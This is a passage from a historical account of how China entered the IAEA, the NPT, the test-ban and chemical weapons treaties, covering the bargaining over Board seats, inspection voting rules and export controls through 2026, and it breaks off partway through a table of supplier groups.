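Wang also said that members could understand "necessary but appropriate" controls on sensitive trade if they adopted them by consensus. But he warned that China could not condone attempts to widen restrictions "arbitrarily and unilaterally" in the name of non-proliferation, because that would hold back the development of other countries. He named nobody, but the obvious target was a group of supplier states, led by the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies, which had been agreeing on export rules among themselves since 1975. China was now a supplier too, and it had no part in writing those rules.

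Nine months later China accepted the agreement that gives the IAEA and its officials legal immunities, but rejected the clauses that would have sent disputes to the International Court of Justice and made the court's opinions decisive. The United Nations' *Agreement of the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1984) prints the reservation and a letter in which Beijing explained that, within those clauses, it objected only to the court's role.

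### Making room on the Board

A seat on the Board of Governors gave a state more influence than membership alone, because the Board approves safeguards agreements, recommends the budget and, subject to the General Conference's approval, appoints the agency's head. In 1983 the Board had 34 members. The General Conference elected 22 of them, with a set number for each region, and the outgoing Board designated the other 12, choosing the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A leading nuclear state could expect to be designated every year, so its seat was permanent in practice.

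China clearly qualified for a designated seat. According to Wang, it could already mine uranium, make fuel, build reactors and reprocess spent fuel. But if the Board had designated China without adding a seat, another state would have had to leave. Members avoided this by amending Article VI.A.1 of the Statute, which governs designation, to add one seat. The Board recommended the amendment in June 1984 "unanimously and even without any discussion", according to its record, which Mayhew quotes. The General Conference adopted it that year.

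Amendments to the Statute take effect only when two-thirds of members have formally accepted them. Mayhew dates that acceptance to 1990. China did not have to wait for it. China has held a designated seat since 1984, and the Board has had 35 members since then.

Many poorer states also wanted more seats on the agency's Board, and had been asking for longer. In 1977 African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states proposed five more elected seats, three for Africa and two for the Middle East and South Asia. They argued that the agency's membership had outgrown its Board. Egypt said in 1983 that the Board had seated 23 of 60 members (38 per cent) in 1957 and 34 of 103 (33 per cent) in 1973.

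Canada answered that nobody had made the case for a larger Board. The United States thought the Board was already among the largest of its kind in the UN system. In 1978 the sponsors cut their request to one extra seat for each region and still failed. Every year the conference asked for more consultations, which Nigeria's delegate called a "vicious circle". Senegal's delegate complained that champions of democracy now tied representation to money and that revolutionaries had turned conservative.

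In June 1984 the Board gave China a seat without discussion, although it was in its seventh year of refusing one to Africa. Pakistan warned that if the Board would not agree to a modest increase in seats, it would soon face demands for a much bigger one. Canada asked whether it was proper to reopen the question of elected seats so soon after adding a place for China.

China's claim succeeded partly because it fitted the existing rule. The Statute reserves seats for the most technically advanced states, so one could be added for China without rethinking that principle. The African proposal rested on fairness between regions, which each region defined differently. By 1982 the Board's chairman had concluded that no formula could win general support.

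Voting arithmetic also helped China. Belgium said in 1985 that no reform could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", meaning enough votes to stop decisions that need a two-thirds majority, such as those on the budget. If every member votes, blocking such a decision takes 12 votes on a Board of either 34 or 35, so China's single seat did not threaten anyone's veto. Five further seats would have raised the number to 14, and a group with just enough votes to block would have lost that power.

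The dispute over elected seats has lasted for decades. In 1999 the conference adopted an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 members, but by 2025 only 68 states had accepted it. It needed 120, and that number rises as new members join.

China's seat at the IAEA fits poorly with its criticism of the NPT. China objected to the treaty because it ranks states by whether they have nuclear weapons, and it had reason to dislike a hierarchy it had not helped design. But it then entered the IAEA's top tier, taking a seat reserved for states with advanced nuclear technology. Other states have also objected to such ranking. In 1988 the Philippines said that this "differentiation in membership" could not be justified in a body open to all states, and in 2015 Iran complained of "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership".

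### Inspectors in China

In September 1985 China offered to let the IAEA inspect some of its civilian nuclear plants, although no rule required it to. The United States, Britain and France already allowed such inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reported that Western diplomats saw the offer as a way to raise international confidence in China, which had ambitious plans for nuclear power. A safeguards agreement followed and, according to the IAEA, came into force on 18 September 1989.

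Agreements of this kind, known as voluntary offers, differ from those that states without nuclear weapons sign under the NPT. Those states must declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors try to account for all of it because missing plutonium may have been taken to make a bomb. Under a voluntary offer, the state lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which ones to inspect. The state leaves military sites off the list and can remove facilities from it later.

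Accepting these inspections is a small concession for a nuclear-armed state, because the inspectors are looking for signs of a weapons programme, which it has no need to hide. If they found plutonium missing from a Chinese power station, they would learn that China might be able to make another bomb, which everyone already knew. No treaty stopped China from making plutonium for weapons at a military plant. In a country without nuclear weapons, the same discovery could be the first sign of a secret weapons programme.

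The IAEA also has to use its inspectors' time where it matters most, so it visits only a few of the sites that nuclear-armed states offer. China still had to keep accounts in the agency's format and admit foreign inspectors to the plants the agency chose. This was a real change for a nuclear industry that had developed in secret, although China kept control over what the inspectors could see.

When governments were negotiating the NPT in the 1960s, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American and British competitors. The United States and Britain responded by offering to open their own civilian plants to inspection. These offers were meant to share the inconvenience, and they did little to restrain anyone's weapons. China's offer had a similar use. It made China look more like the other nuclear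 powers, and it gave foreign suppliers who insisted on safeguards a legal arrangement for applying them.

China later accepted obligations that were not conditions of the seat it had held at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since 1984. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, it joined the conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and on providing help after them. It joined the convention on protecting nuclear material from theft in 1989. At the end of 1998 it signed an additional protocol to its safeguards agreement that gives the IAEA more information, and it brought the protocol into force in 2002.

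### What China could buy

Beijing may have joined the IAEA partly to get American technology, but it had to wait a long time for it. In July 1985 the United States and China signed a civilian nuclear cooperation agreement that would have allowed American companies to sell reactors and fuel to China under licence. The agreement did not require IAEA safeguards on these exports, since both countries already had nuclear weapons. Instead, the two governments promised to work out arrangements for exchanging information and visiting sites.

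Many members of Congress thought this too vague, particularly because they suspected China of helping Pakistan build a bomb. China made its inspection offer that September, while Congress was reviewing the agreement. The offer may have been meant to help, but it did not settle the question of Chinese exports. In December Congress let the agreement take effect on condition that no licences be issued until the president certified, among other things, that the arrangements would keep American supplies in peaceful use and that China had provided more information about its non-proliferation policies.

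No president made the certification for twelve years. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation for additional reasons. President Bill Clinton made the certification in January 1998, after China had joined the NPT and made new promises about its exports.

Other countries were more willing than the United States to sell China nuclear power equipment. In 1986 China signed contracts for French reactors and British turbines for its first large nuclear power station, at Daya Bay near Hong Kong, which began commercial operation in 1994. This weakened American pressure, because China could build power stations without American technology and the American companies that lost the business had reason to lobby for an end to the ban.

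It is hard to say how much IAEA membership contributed to the French and British sales. Membership removed one objection and probably made the contracts easier to defend at home. But France had its own reasons to sell reactors, and China was a large customer with few other foreign suppliers while the American ban lasted. The agency also gave China technical help, on terms set out in a 1990 agreement.

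The entry terms had less effect on China's nuclear exports. *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency*, an opinion article in Defense One, holds that China supplied nuclear facilities or technology to Pakistan, Iran and North Korea despite its membership. The article selects its evidence to support Taiwan's admission, but concern about Chinese exports did continue well into the 1990s. Members had admitted China on a promise to take account of safeguards. They had to bargain over its exports separately afterwards, when they could no longer offer admission in return.

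### Taiwan's reactors

The most specific demand in Wang's speech concerned Taiwan, where IAEA inspectors were already visiting nuclear reactors. Wang asked the agency to put its safeguards dealings with the island on a "non-governmental" footing, but he did not ask it to stop the inspections.

The IAEA carried out the inspections under agreements that the ROC had made while it was still a member. The most important was a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States, which had supplied much of Taiwan's nuclear equipment. It came into force on 6 December 1971, three days before the Board recognised Beijing. The American role made the inspections easier to continue, because the IAEA could point to a member state that was party to the agreement and wanted them.

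The IAEA continued its inspections in Taiwan but gave the island the status Beijing had asked for. It now refers to the island as "Taiwan, China" and calls its relations with the authorities there non-governmental.

Beijing had good reason to settle for a change of label, because on this point its legal position conflicted with its security. Taiwan had begun a nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. According to Defense One, the programme was one to two years away from a bomb when Taipei shut it down in 1988 under American pressure. If the IAEA had accepted Wang's argument that the ROC's signatures were void and left Taiwan in 1984, China would have lost a check on a weapon that could only have been aimed at China.

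The arrangement has worked well technically. Every year since 2006, the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material in Taiwan remained in peaceful use. Taiwan accepts stricter IAEA inspections than China does but has no vote in the agency.

Beijing accepted a different compromise at the Asian Development Bank. Taiwan had been a member since the bank was founded in 1966. When the PRC joined in 1986, Taiwan kept its membership, but the bank renamed it "Taipei, China". Taipei objected to the name, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and still does, but it has remained a member.

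## The nuclear treaties: non-proliferation and the test ban, 1992–1996

China had sat on the IAEA's board for eight years before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. The five states that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons promise not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate towards disarmament. Article IX defines these nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

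China first tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, more than two years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967. It therefore qualified as a nuclear-weapon state without having to ask for the status, although it had taken no part in drafting the treaty. India set off its first nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the cutoff, so it could have joined only by giving up the option of a bomb.

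Beijing nevertheless denounced the treaty for two decades. In the 1970s it saw the NPT as a US-Soviet conspiracy to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, an article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It also complained that the nuclear powers had not promised not to threaten states without nuclear weapons. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018) notes that China had also declined to sign the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, which would have outlawed its own first test a year later.

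China lost little by staying out of the NPT. It already had the bomb, no inspector would have visited its military plants either way, and it had no treaty duty to require safeguards on what it sold. Its absence did not hold up the other members, because the treaty needed ratification by only three named nuclear powers and 40 other states (Johnson 2009). Johnson, a campaigner who reported on the test-ban talks from Geneva and wrote a history of them, *Unfinished Business*, doubts that the NPT would ever have taken effect if its drafters had required every state with nuclear capabilities to ratify it.

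### Joining in 1992

By 1991 staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty was becoming less comfortable for China. France, the only other one of the five recognised nuclear powers that had refused to join, announced that year that it would sign. That would have left China as the only one of the five outside the treaty, alongside India, Israel and Pakistan.

China was also still trying to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In August 1991 Toshiki Kaifu of Japan became the first head of government from a major industrial democracy to visit Beijing since then. Premier Li Peng used the visit to announce that China had decided "in principle" to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. An American under secretary of state had come to Beijing in June largely to ask China to sign. Both governments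 had something to withhold, since Japan was an important source of aid and the US Congress argued every year over China's tariff treatment.

Western governments also remained suspicious of China's nuclear exports. Li repeated that China had never supported proliferation, and signing the treaty made that denial slightly more credible.

It is hard to say how much each of these pressures mattered. According to CGTN, Beijing had already come to see the treaty as good for peace in the 1980s. If so, the events of 1989 to 1991 may mainly have determined when China joined. France's decision to join probably mattered a good deal, because it would leave China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty.

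A foreign ministry spokesman said that China would attach no conditions to its signature. China needed none, because the treaty already gave it the best status available. China joined on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August, according to the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

In return, China accepted some limits on its nuclear exports. In 1983 it had told the IAEA only that it would "take account of" safeguards when it sold nuclear goods. Under the NPT it had to require safeguards on nuclear material and specialised equipment that it supplied to states without nuclear weapons. Other suppliers wanted more and pursued it separately.

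Membership also gave China a say in the treaty's future. The treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it. China attended that conference in 1995 and supported extending the treaty indefinitely, which would also extend the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states.

### A treaty that China helped to write

By contrast, China helped negotiate the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The talks ran from January 1994 to August 1996 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. China could propose text as one of the Conference's 38 members, and it could also block text because the Conference decided by consensus. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford summary of a report on China's part in the talks, calls them the first important disarmament negotiations that China attended from beginning to end.

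A test ban also threatened to hurt China more than the NPT had. By the end of July 1996, the United States had conducted 1,030 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each, according to a Greenpeace count reprinted in Poole (1996), *China's last explosion ends nuclear tests*. The other nuclear powers had more test data and were better prepared to maintain their weapons without explosions. A second Stanford paper, *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, concluded that a ban would constrain China's programme more than any of theirs.

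China therefore wanted time. In October 1993 it promised to help conclude a test-ban treaty "no later than 1996". The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that Johnson co-founded, reported from the talks that China resisted any earlier date because it wanted to keep testing. China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996. One of the 1995 tests came days after the NPT conference, at which the nuclear powers had promised the "utmost restraint" on testing.

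China gave way fairly easily on the basic prohibition. Some nuclear powers had wanted to keep very small tests legal, but in August 1995 France and the United States accepted a ban at any yield. China said in March 1996 that it had always opposed a threshold. It dropped its own wording about the "release of nuclear energy" and accepted an Australian text prohibiting "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The negotiators relied on a shared understanding that these words covered even the smallest yield, and left "explosion" undefined.

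### Peaceful explosions

China first asked for an exemption for civilian nuclear explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a potentially useful technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had both abandoned such programmes over environmental concerns, having gained few economic benefits from them.

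Almost every other delegation objected to allowing civilian nuclear explosions, because the device used is essentially a bomb, and a state could learn what it wanted to know about weapons by testing one. China replied that only the nuclear-weapon states would carry out such explosions, under strict international monitoring.

India then proposed an amendment that would also extend China's exemption to any state that had already conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion. India described its own 1974 test that way, so the amendment would have exempted China's rival too. Pakistan, normally close to China, opposed any exemption because India might benefit from it.

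China got unexpected help in February 1996, when Iran presented a draft treaty that would let four-fifths of the members permit a peaceful nuclear explosion in exceptional circumstances. Several delegations liked this because they thought no proposal would ever win that many votes, so the clause would satisfy China without allowing any explosions. Campaigners, including Johnson, pointed out that weapons laboratories could use the clause to justify designing new devices in the hope of approval, and by the end of March most delegations had turned against it.

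China next approached the other four nuclear powers, offering to accept the Australian wording in exchange for a separate article allowing the members to permit peaceful explosions by consensus. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, left that article out of the complete draft he presented on 28 May.

On 6 June 1996 Sha announced that China could go along with "a temporary ban" so that the talks could finish on time. Two days later China carried out a nuclear test. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Germany's foreign minister said that the test devalued the flexibility China had just shown, and Canada welcomed Sha's statement but saw no support in the Conference for peaceful explosions. Canada suggested that China put its view on record outside the treaty.

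China still wanted something in the text. On 18 June it proposed that the conferences held to review the treaty should consider peaceful explosions as a matter of course. Canada worked with the Chinese delegation on a weaker version, which Ramaker put into Article VIII. It works like this:

1. Ten years after the treaty takes effect, its members may hold a review conference, and any member may ask it to consider allowing peaceful explosions.
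2. The conference can take the idea further only if nobody objects.
3. The members must then amend the treaty at a separate conference, where a single negative vote is enough to defeat the amendment.

The Arms Control Association's *CTB Treaty Executive Summary* calls this a "double hurdle" that is extremely unlikely to be cleared. The ten years have not begun, because the treaty has not yet taken effect.

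Most delegates at first assumed that China would trade away its demand for the exemption in return for something it valued more. Johnson reports that they became less sure as China put more effort into the demand, and that by June Beijing had staked so much prestige on it that it needed a face-saving formula. The review clause provided one. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists the clause among the treaty's main elements but does not mention how hard it would be to use.

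### Whose evidence counts

The treaty provides for a worldwide monitoring network of 321 stations. Of these, 170 measure tremors in the ground, 80 detect radioactive particles, 60 detect low-frequency sound in the air and 11 detect sound under water. Some governments also have satellites, aircraft and sensors of their own, which diplomats call national technical means. The negotiators disagreed about whether a state could use evidence from these to demand an inspection of another state.

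China's opening position, which its delegation stated in September 1995, was that it would not accept an inspection triggered by national technical means or by "any other information" from outside the treaty's own network. Few states had such monitoring equipment, and the United States had the most. Sha called this sort of evidence selective and subjective, and complained that Washington had made itself the "world police". Both China and Pakistan said that false American intelligence had already been used against them.

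The United States took the opposite view, that a state should be able to cite any information it had. American officials pointed to Iraq, whose advanced nuclear programme had come to light only in 1991, as proof that an international system could miss things. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, said the United States would not join a treaty that excluded such information.

Many non-aligned countries sided with China at first because they too had no satellites. Their support weakened as others suggested compromises. France proposed giving national evidence less weight than data from the network, and South Africa wanted the treaty's own staff to evaluate it first. Iran had firmly opposed national evidence, but in its February draft it accepted that such evidence could supplement the network's data.

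The final text is close to what the United States wanted. A request for an inspection may rest on the network's data, national technical means, or both. Members must use their national means in line with international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". That phrase could somewhat reassure China and other sceptics, and delegates understood the reference to international law to rule out espionage. But the American government held that the words about sovereignty added no new restriction, a view reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. Ramaker also stated for the record that verification should use objective information and respect sovereignty.

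China had also wanted the treaty to consider satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors as monitoring technologies. International satellites would have made members less dependent on American ones. Sha signalled in March 1996 that China was reconsidering this position. Article IV mentions both technologies only as possible additions to be examined later.

### Thirty votes out of fifty-one

After losing most of the argument about evidence, China concentrated on who would decide whether to send inspectors. An Executive Council of 51 members makes that decision. Africa has 10 seats; North America and Western Europe, 10; Latin America and the Caribbean, 9; South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, 8; Eastern Europe, 7; and the Middle East and South Asia, 7.

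American negotiators wanted inspectors to arrive quickly because aftershocks fade and some radioactive gases soon decay. Under what delegates called a "red light", an inspection would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. Under a "green light", it would go ahead only if the council voted for it.

China wanted inspections to require the council's approval and to proceed slowly. It proposed compulsory consultations of up to three days, followed by up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. Two-thirds of the council would have to approve a first, limited inspection, and two-thirds would have to approve again before the inspectors could do anything more intrusive.

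Ramaker's May draft required the council to approve an inspection, but only by a simple majority. The United States said it could accept this. Sha said China could not, because sending inspectors into a country was a matter of substance, and the council would need a two-thirds majority for other matters of substance. He called the issue "make or break". When the June draft kept the simple majority, he said China would be unable to sign.

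Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept a three-fifths majority, provided that China accepted national technical means as evidence. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), China reckoned that 30 votes was the lowest number at which the United States and its allies could not count on getting an inspection whatever the evidence. Washington gave in during August, and the treaty now requires "at least 30 affirmative votes". That is slightly less than three-fifths of 51, which is 30.6, and exactly halfway between the two sides' original positions:

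| Rule | Votes needed to inspect | Members who can block by withholding support |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 26 | 26 |
| Final treaty | 30 | 22 |
| Two-thirds | 34 | 18 |

The last column follows from the size of the council. If 22 members withhold their support, only 29 are left to approve the inspection, one short of the number required. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against, which helps a country whose friends would rather not defend it openly.

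The rule gives China some protection, but not a veto. If all 17 members from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe voted for an inspection, a pessimistic assumption for Beijing since the eastern group includes Russia, the United States would need 13 of the other 34 members. China would have to keep 22 of those 34 from agreeing, compared with 26 under a simple majority and 18 under its own two-thirds rule.

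China could expect to be one of the 22 members needed to block an inspection in the test ban treaty's Executive Council. The five nuclear powers had all wanted permanent seats on the council, but other states disliked the idea. The negotiators instead reserved a third of each region's seats for states chosen partly by nuclear capability and financial contribution. In practice, this lets the main nuclear states keep their seats continuously, much as China does on the IAEA's board.

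China did not get the delays it had asked for. If another member or the council asks a state to explain a suspicious event, that state must do so within 48 hours. The council must decide on an inspection request within 96 hours, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They may stay for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 days. The inspected state can protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty, and the council can penalise a government for a frivolous request.

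The change to 30 votes was the only substantive amendment to the June draft. Washington had insisted that nobody reopen that text, but then reopened it for China. India, whose own objections had not changed the draft, was furious. But China had more leverage, because Washington believed the Chinese would sign if they got this change. India was asking the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, which none of them would accept.

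### The forty-four states

A treaty takes legal effect only once enough states have ratified it, and its drafters decide how many states and which ones must do so. Sweden's early draft of the test ban required ratification by 40 states, including the five nuclear powers. Australia preferred a simple number of ratifications, so that no single government could delay the treaty for the others.

China proposed a much stricter condition, under which the treaty would take effect a year after ratification by every member of the Conference on Disarmament and every state known to the IAEA to have a nuclear reactor. The main purpose was to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the NPT and either had nuclear weapons or could make them. China was particularly concerned about India, because it did not want to give up testing while a neighbour and rival remained free to develop its weapons.

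Britain and Russia were at least as insistent on including the three. The United States was willing to name only the five nuclear powers, and suggested that states that had ratified could meet after two years and waive the remaining requirements. China called this discrimination against the five. Some negotiators suspected another motive, since Sha had said that China would stop testing once the treaty was in force. If the treaty never entered into force, China could go on testing indefinitely.

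India said on 20 June 1996 that it would not sign without a commitment to disarmament and would not let the treaty's wording put pressure on it. Ramaker offered a more flexible formula the same day, but Britain and Russia rejected it. His draft of 28 June named 44 states, all of which must ratify. They are the states that took part in the Conference and appeared on the IAEA's lists of countries with reactors.

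China's concession here was small. It had asked for every state in either category and accepted only those in both, and the waiting period after the last ratification fell from a year to 180 days. India, Israel and Pakistan were all on the list. The Stanford summary lists the ratification condition and possible abuse of inspections as the two points on which China held out hardest. Johnson adds that Sha never called the condition a "make or break" issue, so China might have accepted something looser if Britain and Russia had done so first.

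Whatever Beijing's real limit was, the condition made the treaty's entry into force depend on India, which had already refused to join. India blocked consensus in Geneva in August, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The vote opened the treaty for signature but did not change the list of 44 states that had to ratify it.

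### The last test and the signature

China carried out its 45th and last acknowledged test on 29 July 1996, a few hours before the talks resumed in Geneva. Poole put its yield at about 5,000 tons of TNT, a quarter to a third that of the Hiroshima bomb. China then declared a moratorium. It had announced in June that it would conduct one more test and then stop, although Australia, Japan, Mexico and others had asked it to stop at once.

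China signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature, immediately after the United States. Arnett's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms-control policy. Accepting the test ban was a larger sacrifice than joining the NPT because it limited China's own weapons programme while that programme was much less developed than those of the United States and Russia.

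Still, China gave up testing only after completing the tests it had planned. By then the other four nuclear powers had stopped, so China would have been alone in continuing. A former Chinese negotiator, writing in China Daily (2014), recalled that Washington had put "great pressure" on China during the talks. The Stanford summary also mentions Beijing's wish to put economic development first and to fit in with a general trend towards cooperation. China could have acted on all of these motives without thinking the treaty was fair.

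### Thirty years without ratification

The treaty was still not in force on the thirtieth anniversary of its signature, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* noted in September 2026. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

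The list of 44 gives China little reason to ratify before the other holdouts. Its ratification could not bring the treaty into force without theirs, but would make it harder for China to resume testing if one of them did. The rule China helped to write gives it a veto over the treaty, which it can use while sharing the blame with several other governments.

Beijing says it wants the test ban treaty to take effect. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report to the other NPT members, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that China has kept its moratorium and done nothing contrary to the test ban. China has also been the second-largest contributor since 2020 to the Vienna commission preparing for the treaty. It agreed to build 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, and had finished all but one station by April 2026. The commission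 had certified six of the stations as meeting its standards.

The United States disputes that China has kept its word. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that he also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden the 2020 test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) records that Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

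A second American official gave the Conference more detail on 23 February. The official described a magnitude 2.75 event that looked like neither an earthquake nor a mining blast, according to the National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, says the seismic data came from the Makanchi station in neighbouring Kazakhstan. The test-ban organisation replied that the available data were not enough to support the American claim.

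The public evidence does not settle whether the accusation is true. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that no other government has confirmed it, though it fits what some independent experts already suspected. An inspection soon after the event might have helped, but CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence institute, points out that nobody can use the treaty's inspection procedure until the treaty is in force.

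If the test ban treaty had been in force in June 2020, with the United States as a member, Washington could have used its own intelligence to support a request for an on-site inspection. China had tried to prevent that use of intelligence in 1996. The request would have needed 30 votes, and a small tremor and secret American evidence might not have persuaded that many governments. China had held out for the higher number with such a case in mind.

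The risk of open testing has grown as well. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume tests, and that President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting them, an accusation both countries deny. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising an on-site inspection in Namibia, according to *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Kommersant's interview with Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation. They were there by invitation and have no right to enter Lop Nur or any other test site.

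## The chemical weapons treaty and the export-control groups, 1987–2004

Before it turned to the test ban, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would also bring foreign inspectors into China. The convention prohibits making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy any they have. China took part in the negotiations, which ended in September 1992, and signed on 13 January 1993, the first possible day. It ratified on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the treaty took effect. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) notes that both countries were in time to be founding members of the organisation that runs the treaty and to sit on its Executive Council.

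Beijing had argued mainly about inspections demanded by a rival, Western controls on trade in chemicals, and the chemical weapons Japan left in China in 1945, and it did best on the Japanese weapons.

### Inspections at short notice

Most inspections under the treaty are routine visits to plants that governments have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of a site it names, declared or not.

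Delegations disagreed about how these inspections should work. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), some would allow a state only a few hours to prepare, others wanted 72 or 144, and even six months was discussed. Some wanted nearly unrestricted access, while others would, in exceptional cases, have limited inspectors to flying over the site. One group wanted every inspection to require approval by two-thirds of the Executive Council.

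China was in the cautious camp. In June 1992 it submitted joint papers on inspections, trade and other subjects with eleven other developing countries, including India, Pakistan and Iran, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) records. The committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, then proposed a compromise, and the treaty kept its main rules:

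1. A state that wants an inspection sends its request to the council and to the head of the treaty's secretariat, who starts preparing at once. It can keep the exact location back until 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
2. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of all its members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.
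3. The inspected state can take up to 120 hours before it lets the inspectors in, if it has secrets to protect that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
4. It can also limit what they see once they are inside, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

The last two rules met much of China's concern about military secrets, but the voting rule did not. To stop an inspection, a state needs the support of 31 of the council's 41 members. This may help explain why China fought so hard in the test-ban talks four years later for the opposite arrangement, under which an inspection needs 30 of 51 votes to go ahead.

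China recorded its remaining objections in two declarations, which did not change its obligations under the treaty. Both appear in the treaty's official register, the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. In one, China warned that fewer states would want to belong if members abused challenge inspections. In the other, it said it was "firmly opposed" to any abuse that endangered its sovereignty and security.

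China seems to have made a serious effort to comply. Medeiros reports that China submitted its initial and annual declarations, put a vice-premier in charge of implementation and helped to train inspectors, while Congress delayed and complicated American compliance. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country had received 710 inspections by March 2025.

### The weapons Japan left behind

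When Japan surrendered in 1945, its army buried or dumped large numbers of chemical weapons in China. Hu (1992), a member of the Chinese delegation, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had found about 2.3 million munitions and dealt with some 300,000 of them, and that the weapons had directly harmed more than 2,000 people (*Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting*). Hu did not name Japan, referring only to "a foreign State".

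Delegations disagreed over who should be responsible for destroying abandoned chemical weapons. Many thought each state should destroy whatever lay on its own territory, which would have left the job to China. Others replied that this would punish the victim. China's *Proposals on the Issue of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1992) offered draft treaty wording that required the state that had abandoned the weapons to destroy them within five years of the treaty taking effect if they had already been found, or within two years of discovery otherwise. China also proposed letting the two states concerned negotiate their own solution, which gave Japan some room to bargain.

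The treaty adopted China's principle that the state abandoning chemical weapons in another country must provide all the money, experts and equipment needed to destroy them, while the country where the weapons lie only has to cooperate. This demand placed little burden on most of the other governments, since few had left large numbers of chemical weapons abroad.

Enforcing Japan's obligation to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China has been harder. Japan should have finished by 2007, ten years after the treaty took effect, but has repeatedly missed its deadlines, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to fully, thoroughly destroy its abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the weapons have been found at more than 120 places in 18 provinces and regions. At the Executive Council in March 2026, China was still pressing Japan to speed up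 the work.

### Trade in chemicals

Many chemicals that go into weapons also go into pesticides, plastics and medicines. Since 1985 the members of the Australia Group, mostly Western states, had been agreeing among themselves which of these chemicals to control and which buyers to watch. China and other developing countries argued that these separate controls should end, because a state that had accepted the treaty's inspections should be free to buy what it liked. Western governments replied that every state has a right to control its own exports.

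Under the compromise in Article XI, members may not keep restrictions on peaceful trade that conflict with the treaty. The article does not specify whether the Australia Group's controls conflict with it. Von Wagner thought the controls would lose their legitimacy as the treaty succeeded in eliminating chemical weapons. The group's members did not draw this conclusion, and the group still exists.

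China at first demanded an end to "all export controls inconsistent with the Convention", but in 2002 it issued its own controls on chemical exports. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* reports that these match the Australia Group's lists. China has consulted with the group since 2006 but is not a member.

### How the supplier groups work

The Australia Group is one of several bodies in which exporting states coordinate their controls. The four that matter here are:

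| Group | Began | Exports covered | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | Nuclear material and equipment | Member since 1997 |
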